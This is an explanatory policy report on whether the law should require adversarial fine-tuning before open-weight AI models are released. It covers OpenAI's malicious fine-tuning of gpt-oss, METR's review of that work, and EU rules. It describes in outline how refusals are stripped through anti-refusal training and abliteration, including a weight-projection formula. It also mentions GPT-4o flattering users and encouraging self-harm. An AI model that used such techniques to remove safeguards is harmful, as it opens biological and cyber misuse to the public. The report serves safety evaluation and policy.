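# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a legal condition for releasing open-weight AI models

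## Why testing the released version of an open-weight model is not enough

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer usually tests it before release, but anyone who downloads it can train it further, and the result may behave quite differently from the version the developer tested. One response is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains its own model as an attacker would, to learn what harm an attacker could do with it, before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did this voluntarily before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers and researchers disagree about whether the law should require such a test before release.

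### What publishing the weights allows

Weights are the numbers inside a model that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026, likens them to knobs and dials in a machine. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The largest of Meta's Llama-3 models has 405 billion weights. Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can run the model.

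A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers and sells access. It can read requests, filter answers, close an account or replace the model overnight. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls. It can ship a filter with the model, but the user can switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

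There are still good reasons to publish model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A university or small firm can instead adapt a published model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on its own machines. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, adds that a broad community can examine such models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.

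Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI reverted to the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a repaired version but could not have made anyone adopt it. A hosting site can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it does not stop motivated users who find the file elsewhere or saved it earlier. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model, since it runs on their own computers and needs no internet connection.

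How much this matters depends on what the models can do, and open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading US models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

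### Willingness and ability

The usual safety test for an open-weight model is to send it harmful requests and count how often it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this test has a basic flaw because it examines only the version the developer releases. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on new data or tasks, can change two separate things about that version: its willingness to answer a harmful request and its ability, meaning how good the answer is.

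A model's refusals are easy to remove. Anti-refusal training fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) did this with only 51 requests. A user may even weaken refusals by accident when fine-tuning on harmless data.

Another method, refusal ablation (also "abliteration"), needs no training at all. The attacker runs the model on harmful and on harmless prompts, averages its internal activity for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction *r* associated with refusing. Replacing each weight matrix *W* that writes to the model's running internal state by

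*W* − (*r r*ᵀ / ‖*r*‖²) *W*

removes whatever *W* would have written along that direction. Both methods are forms of tampering, a term that covers any change to a model's weights or internal workings after release. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, NPR reported, against about 600 in 2024.

Giving a model a dangerous ability takes more work, because an attacker has to gather material from a dangerous field and train the model on it, perhaps with tools such as a web browser. *Public Safety* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes a case from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's choice to leave out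 a dangerous capability is "far from final" once the weights are public. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could also gain dangerous skills without anyone intending harm, as a by-product of training for general science or defensive security work.

A test that mistakes refusal for lack of knowledge can mislead badly. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer them, so that score does not measure what the model knows.

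Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measure willingness and ability apart and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The researchers measure compliance by asking open-ended harmful questions and having a second model judge whether each answer complied. They measure accuracy with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They record which of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, so they get an answer even if the model would refuse to give one. They then multiply compliance by accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model that complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly scores 0.035. If its refusals are removed so that it complies with 95 per cent of harmful requests, and its knowledge stays the same,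 it scores 0.665. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the safety gap, and they found that it was wider in larger models across the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families.

The product is a rough measure. A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may not be able to help a person through a laboratory procedure. The toolkit's attacks also target refusals, so the gap it measures leaves out most of the capability that training in a dangerous field could add. The product still captures more than a count of refusals does, and few developers publish even that much. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. One family followed all four evaluation practices they propose for such models, and most followed none.

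### Elicitation, attackers and thresholds

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through training, tools, prompts or extra computation. For example, a model that fails a programming puzzle on its first attempt may solve it once it can run its own code and try again. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. If evaluators don't explain the elicitation they used, the score they report mostly reflects their test set-up.

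*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" more narrowly, for training that makes behaviour the model could already reach more reliable, and "creation" for training that extends what the model can reach. The difference may well affect how much data and money an attacker needs. Both kinds of training matter for a release decision, because the attacker ends up with the capability either way.

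How much elicitation a test should attempt depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, with what skill, money, data and time. "A graduate student with one rented processor, public datasets and a free weekend" is a threat model. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by a Chinese safety organisation and a Chinese model developer, distinguish four kinds of downstream actor, that is, people who obtain the weights after release:

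- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and leave the weights alone
- skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools
- professional teams able to retrain the whole model and build software around it
- well-resourced actors with private data and computing power comparable to a developer's

A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users then only need to download it. A threat model based on the typical user's skill will therefore set the testing standard too low.

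A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold release, under its own policy or an outside rule. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the High capability threshold in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could already get. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer has no controls left to limit the harm from a mistake. They would also judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do. They say ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

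The assessment also depends on what the model is compared with. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, while marginal risk is what its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a new model can guide a novice through most of a dangerous procedure, and a model already on the web can do so nearly as well, the absolute risk is high but the marginal risk is small. NTIA framed its analysis around marginal risk. The weakness of this approach, as Bengio and colleagues warn, is that small additions accumulate. Five releases that each raise the best available score by two points raise it by ten in total, even though each increase looks small on its own.

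### The prediction problem

A test before release is a forecast of what other people will later manage to do with the model. The shorthand below only distinguishes three scores and does not come from any of the works named here. All three scores are from the same test of a dangerous skill, scored from 0 to 100.

- *T* is the capability threshold.
- *D* is the highest score the developer's own attack reaches before release.
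- *A*(*t*) is the highest score that outsiders reach by time *t* after release.

A rule built on adversarial fine-tuning permits release when *D* < *T*. If *T* marks the right level, safety requires *A*(*t*) to stay below *T* for as long as the model is useful to an attacker. The developer can check *D* in its own laboratory, but on the day of release nobody can check *A*(*t*) for later dates.

*A*(*t*) also never falls, because it records the best result so far, and a method that has worked once remains available since nobody can recall the weights. It may rise as attackers find better data and training methods or cheaper hardware. The skill required can also drop quickly. Noam Schwartz, head of the security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that a person with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can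 now do it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60 and a model scores 35 as released, leaving a margin of 25 points. The developer fine-tunes it for harm and reaches 50. The margin is now 10 points, and the model still passes. A year later, an outside team with a better dataset fine-tunes the model to 63, which is above the threshold even though the model properly passed the developer's test.

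In general, the rule protects the public only while *A*(*t*) − *D* is smaller than *T* − *D*, that is, while the outsiders' lead over the developer is smaller than the margin by which the model passed. Here the lead was 13 points and the margin 10. The test revealed 15 of the 28 points between the released model's score and the score outsiders eventually reached, but the 13 it missed were enough to take the model over the threshold.

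The developer's test can also overestimate what outsiders will achieve. A developer with better training methods than anyone outside might push *D* to 65 while outsiders never get past 55, and the rule would then block a model that would have stayed under the threshold. *A*(*t*) is hard to measure even after release, because criminals, unlike researchers, mostly do not publish their results.

### Where views divide

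People disagree about whether developers can usually match or exceed in their tests what outsiders later achieve by fine-tuning the model. If they can, a pass is good evidence of safety. If outsiders regularly do better, a pass may give false reassurance.

Another question is where to set the pass mark. A rule could require *D* to fall below *T*, perhaps by a margin that allows for later progress. It could also be based on marginal risk, measured by how far *D* exceeds what people can already do with existing open-weight models. In the example, a score of 63 would be an increase of only one point if a rival model already let anyone reach 62.

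People also disagree about who should run the test and who should have to comply with a requirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing, and that this would have to include China to be effective. He did not specify that the tests should include fine-tuning. CaseMark, a company that had signed the industry letter, replied that the proposal left open who defines "sufficiently capable", who administers the test, who pays, and what happens to a small research group that cannot afford a six-figure evaluation before every release.

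## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for harm

OpenAI settled most of these questions itself when it tested gpt-oss before release. Its staff chose which attacker to imitate, carried out the attack and judged the result, and three outside reviewers commented on the method. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, call the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They published their account on 5 August 2025, the same day as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the two models and the rest of their safety testing.

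The team wanted to know how capable a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss would be compared with models people could already use, how much the scores would rise with stronger elicitation, and how easily outsiders could apply the same methods after release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of severe risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm only in biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches High capability in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be well short of that, and doubted that more fine-tuning would help much because it had already trained the model on many software and research tasks.

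OpenAI fine-tuned a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from shortly before the end of training. The model card gives scores for the released version, so its numbers do not exactly match those in the paper.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who is technically skilled, knows machine learning, has strong training infrastructure and can collect data on harmful subjects. The attacker also has a large compute budget, such as a seven-figure sum in dollars, but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker most resembles the professional team, one of the four kinds of downstream actor that Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish.

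A seven-figure budget is large for a model of this size. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. If each hour rents for two dollars, the run would cost $4.2 million. An attacker near the top of the assumed budget range could afford that much computing, so expertise probably limits such an attacker more than money does.

The team attacked gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards the good attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate finished examples. Reinforcement learning suits a model like gpt-oss, which reasons at length before answering, because it can add skills while largely preserving that reasoning. The team used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models,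 and set gpt-oss to its highest reasoning effort in both training and testing.

The simulated attacker therefore had better training tools than most real ones would. To avoid giving attackers instructions, Wallace and colleagues describe their methods only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private, so outside researchers can follow the reasoning but cannot rerun the attack. The team thought the benefit of sharing the general approach outweighed the remaining risk.

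### Anti-refusal training

The released gpt-oss-120b did well on the usual safety tests. In *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI reports that a grading model found no unsafe answers to its standard set of requests for violent illicit advice. When testers wrapped harmful requests in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), at least 97.9 per cent of the answers in each category were safe.

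In anti-refusal training, Wallace and colleagues ran a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After light adjustment of the training settings, the refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero. The model also kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This matters because a test that damaged the model's general ability would understate what a careful attacker could achieve.

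OpenAI had already used the technique to make "helpful-only" versions of its closed models for internal testing. In the later experiments, the team used the anti-refusal version of gpt-oss as a comparison, to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of teaching the model something.

### Training for biology

The team then tried to improve the model's ability in biology, again by reinforcement learning, with a web browser and specialist data. gpt-oss could already use a browser, but OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk, so the team trained the model to browse better. During each attempt, the model could alternate between reasoning and reading web pages.

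The training data came from several sources:

- public question sets, including the biology part of GPQA and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, whose questions stand in for hazardous knowledge
- OpenAI's own sets, including questions on organic chemistry and a set on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written sources leave out, which it built with the firm Gryphon Scientific
- laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors
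- browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool
- the data from the anti-refusal training

Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss trailed human experts most at debugging protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. To fix this, the team had o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, insert mistakes into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of these datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Since the High threshold in biology concerns help to novices, they treat the results as closer to an upper bound on what a novice could get from the model.

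### The biology benchmarks

The team measured the result on four internal benchmarks. The table combines the expert baselines from the paper and the model card.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is obscure to outsiders | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
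| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix an error in a published protocol | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this test. Scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used in the laboratory, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. The benchmark has 52 protocols with three questions each. Because the protocols are not on the web, a model with a browser cannot look up the answers.

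The baselines are less solid than they appear. The one for TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 experts, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the top two or three. The baseline for ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, comes from 19 scientists, and OpenAI describes it in two ways. Wallace and colleagues call 54 per cent the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* gives it as the experts' consensus score. The scores also depend on language models, which graded the written answers, though OpenAI checked the grader for the long-form questions against a biosecurity expert.

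The effect of fine-tuning was clearest on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. On ProtocolQA, it still scored below the experts, even after training on data made for that task.

### Comparisons with o3 and other open-weight models

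The team compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. They chose o3 as the reference point because OpenAI had judged it to be below High capability in biology. Whether that was a good choice depends on what should count as passing. o3 was not far below High, since a few weeks earlier OpenAI had begun to treat another closed system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge benchmark and scored lower on the other three. That lead is doubtful, because *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports a higher score for o3 on that benchmark. A one-point difference between two versions of the test means little either way.

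The team also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Gpt-oss was generally the strongest. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, and its differences from all three models on Gryphon Free Response were too small to distinguish from noise. Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing it.

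The comparison was uneven, however, because the team did not fine-tune the three rivals for harm or give them the same browsing tool. It used jailbreaks to get round their refusals instead. The results therefore understate what an attacker could do with the rivals, and so probably overstate how much gpt-oss added. To reduce this problem, the team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to combine DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

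The timing of other releases also affected the conclusion. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, and OpenAI cites their scores as the reason for concluding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have appeared to add more risk.

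### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, helped run four further tests. They covered work with particular human pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for the team to include.

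gpt-oss cannot process images, so the virology test used only the 101 questions that did not need them. The average human expert scored 22 per cent on the original test, which includes images, so that figure is not a fair baseline for the text-only version.

SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI reports that in those assessments the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model but was less reliable than o3 and showed less depth. The comparison with DeepSeek's model is somewhat uncertain because of the software that gave that model a browser.

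### Where the biological gains came from

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. Removing refusals is cheap, and OpenAI had already trained the released model to browse. Attackers with far less than a seven-figure budget could therefore probably have achieved much of the gain, although they would have lacked the team's extra browsing training. The specialist data seems to have added less, perhaps because gpt-oss was close to its limit or because the data was not good enough to improve it further.

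The team also had the model answer each tacit knowledge question many times and took the most common answer, but this extra computation did not improve the score.

Another experiment tested whether cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training had made the model weaker in biology. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material, reusing a filter from GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, after giving o4-mini the same anti-refusal training. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no substantial effect.

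Wallace and colleagues draw two lessons from this experiment. Reducing the biology data did not bring an easy gain in safety, but attackers might not gain much by putting the data back either. The second inference is weaker because the experiment compares two different models, and because it tests halving biology data in general, which gives little evidence about what the most hazardous documents would add. Wallace and colleagues themselves list further training on the filtered documents as a way an attacker might do better than they did.

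### Cybersecurity

OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. That would require a model to carry out long sequences of steps by itself, which is much harder than helping someone write code. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to work in a computer terminal equipped with common tools for testing and breaking security.

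The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from security competitions in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges ranged from high school to college level, though some were ungraded, and covered areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and attacks on websites. The team reserved professional-level challenges for the final test and used Cybench, a separate public benchmark, to decide when to stop training.

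The model could also browse the web, where people publish solutions to many of these challenges. To stop it from looking them up, the team used o3 to search for websites with solutions or source code, then blocked them. The team also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or, with a few exceptions, its name. They did not see the model use its browser to cheat.

A second test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to break into from start to finish. The team rated four as easy and one as medium. In the medium one, the model has to move between several of an online shop's machines and exploit a different weakness at each stage. The team had no measurements of human performance, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the competition challenges.

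Fine-tuning made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model scores three percentage points below o3 on those challenges, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. No model solved any of the cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any range even then.

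Every model scored zero, so all of them lacked the skill the ranges measure, but the scores don't indicate how close any of them came or whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss closer.

### Why the cybersecurity gains were small

The two changes that had helped most in biology helped little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss never refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 per cent.

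When the model failed, it was usually because it was generally weak at working through long tasks. It misjudged how long commands would take, gave up on promising approaches too soon, ignored hints or made errors using its tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred security puzzles added little. If they are right, an attacker would gain more from better software around the model, or from better general training, than from more security data.

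The team tried other ways to raise the score. It had gpt-oss imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, first in the original wording and then in gpt-oss's own words. It also had the model generate several possible next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss to o3's level.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, the authors fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts:

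pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^m), where m = k^α

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail for the same reasons. Attempts are independent if *α* is 1, and each further attempt adds less if it is lower. If *p* were 5 per cent and attempts were independent, the model would need 27 tries to reach a score of 75 per cent. If *α* were 0.5, it would need about 27 squared, or 730. Based on the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent.

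Whether 367 attempts would deter anyone depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own machine could make that many unnoticed, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. The estimate is also rough, because the formula's predicted success rate approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase, even though the model may never be able to solve some challenges.

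### The authors' conclusions and their limits

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either area, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports the same main results against o3 and the open-weight models, but its last sentence no longer mentions the release decision. Instead, Wallace and colleagues write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited".

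The paper gives several reasons why an attacker might do better than OpenAI did, although its title refers to "worst-case" risks. The training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it contained many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The software around the model was basic, and other researchers had improved results by having one model divide a task among several others. Specialised security programs, or combining gpt-oss with other models, might also have helped. In the model card, OpenAI describes the results on the competition challenges as likely lower bounds on the model's capability.

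OpenAI's team had better training methods than most outsiders, but these gaps partly offset that advantage. An attacker with a specialised dataset or better software could outperform the team in a particular area.

The measurements also have problems. Most of the biology questions are harmless stand-ins for steps that would be difficult in a real attack. Some margins of error are several percentage points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. Benchmark scores leave out practical matters such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

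Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They expect even small open-weight models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. The test would then offer no way to release such models safely. They call for methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

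### METR's review of the method

Three outside parties reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the final tests: the evaluation group METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies how AI agents exploit software flaws. In October, METR (2025) published its own account of the process. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it had to submit the account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

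OpenAI asked only for recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve elicitation or add evaluations, and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the overall capabilities of gpt-oss or whether OpenAI should release it.

The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI first tried the method. They also had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the researchers. OpenAI received their comments before running the experiments on gpt-oss. METR could therefore influence the design of the test, but it did not run the attack or independently check the results.

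METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six concerned additional evaluations, three asked for information, and one suggested a safeguard. It marked six of the 17 as highly urgent:

- check the reliability of ProtocolQA
- fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA
- show how scores change with more computation at the time of answering
- state what computing power, expertise and data the assumed attackers have
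- separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability
- give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify them

ProtocolQA figures so prominently because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold, so METR thought that a model's score on ProtocolQA might decide whether OpenAI classified the model as High. An earlier version of the benchmark had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI responded to the second recommendation on the list by having o3 generate faulty protocols for the training data.

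The review therefore improved the test in ways that could have affected the outcome. The uncorrected benchmark would have made gpt-oss and the models it was compared with look better at debugging protocols than they were. The extra data gave OpenAI more reason to think that gpt-oss could not easily learn the skill.

It is unclear how many recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. In *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other reviewers made only five, but six of the 12 urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled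 some recommendations.

OpenAI lists three urgent recommendations that it did not adopt. The first was to let models choose the best of several attempts in all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little from doing more. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI thought removing it would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how far an open-weight model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so measuring this would reveal little.

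METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model did not cover harmful fine-tuning that starts from an improved version of gpt-oss. For example, a biotechnology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which someone else could then fine-tune for harm. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess this case.

The main disagreement was over the criteria for passing. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the one on criteria as only partly addressed. OpenAI had not published which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High, or why. It said it decided holistically, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the issue again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in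 advance, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

OpenAI thus published much of the evidence for *D*, the score its attack reached, but not *T*, the threshold that score had to stay below. Readers can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, but they cannot work out how close it came to High capability or check that OpenAI applied its own rule. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. New benchmarks can make that difficult, so it suggests as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

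## What laws and voluntary commitments require today

As of December 2026, no rule in force in the European Union, in California or at US federal level expressly requires developers to perform adversarial fine-tuning before publishing a model's weights. OpenAI chose to fine-tune gpt-oss for harm as a test, and a developer releasing a similar model today could probably skip that step without breaking any law. The EU comes closest to requiring it. Its AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, and a voluntary code that supports the Act lists fine-tuning as one way to find out what a model can do. American rules mostly require developers to publicly describe whatever testing they choose to do.

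### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely through the EU. Providers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The article contains no reference to fine-tuning. A developer that paid people to try jailbreaks on the finished model could claim to have done adversarial testing, although a regulator might reply that this falls short of the state of the art for a model anyone can retrain.

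Developers who publish a model's weights still have these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated text of July 2026). The Act's preamble calls for a model to be evaluated "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (*Recital 114*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

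The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce the duties by demanding information, access to models or recalls.

### Elicitation under the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following an approved code of practice or by satisfying the European Commission in some other adequate way. The Commission describes the existing code, which independent experts drafted, as "a voluntary tool". Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the drafting groups assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

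An appendix to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. It introduces fine-tuning, extra computation when the model answers, better tools and prompt engineering with the words "such as", so no single technique is compulsory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reported practice with this appendix, also treats fine-tuning as one example among several.

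The appendix then sets a minimum that matters more for open weights, requiring signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario they are studying. Anyone misusing an open-weight model can retrain it, and a developer can hardly match that person's capabilities without retraining the model too. A signatory that publishes weights is therefore nearly obliged to do adversarial fine-tuning, though no clause explicitly requires it.

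Signatories still have some discretion over how much testing they do, because they write the risk scenarios themselves. If the biology scenario involves a lone novice who downloads the released model and asks it questions, the developer can match that person in testing without any fine-tuning. The developer has to do much more if the scenario involves a professional team that strips the safeguards and passes the modified model on to novices. Scenarios must be "appropriate", so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could object to one that left out obvious attackers.

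Samwald and colleagues also require signatories to test any safeguards that the case for release depends on under adversarial pressure, giving fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. The safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer plans to distribute the model. A developer that relied on refusals would struggle to justify publishing weights on these terms, because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. It could argue instead, as OpenAI did, that the model lacks the dangerous ability even when it doesn't refuse. That argument depends mostly on how well the developer elicited the model's abilities.

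### Release and reporting under the Code

Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using risk tiers that they define themselves. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation in the tests, safeguards that people later disable, and improvements in capability after the assessment. In this report's notation, a signatory must keep *D*, the score its own attack reached, far enough below the threshold *T* to leave room for what outsiders may add. Samwald and colleagues give no figure for the margin.

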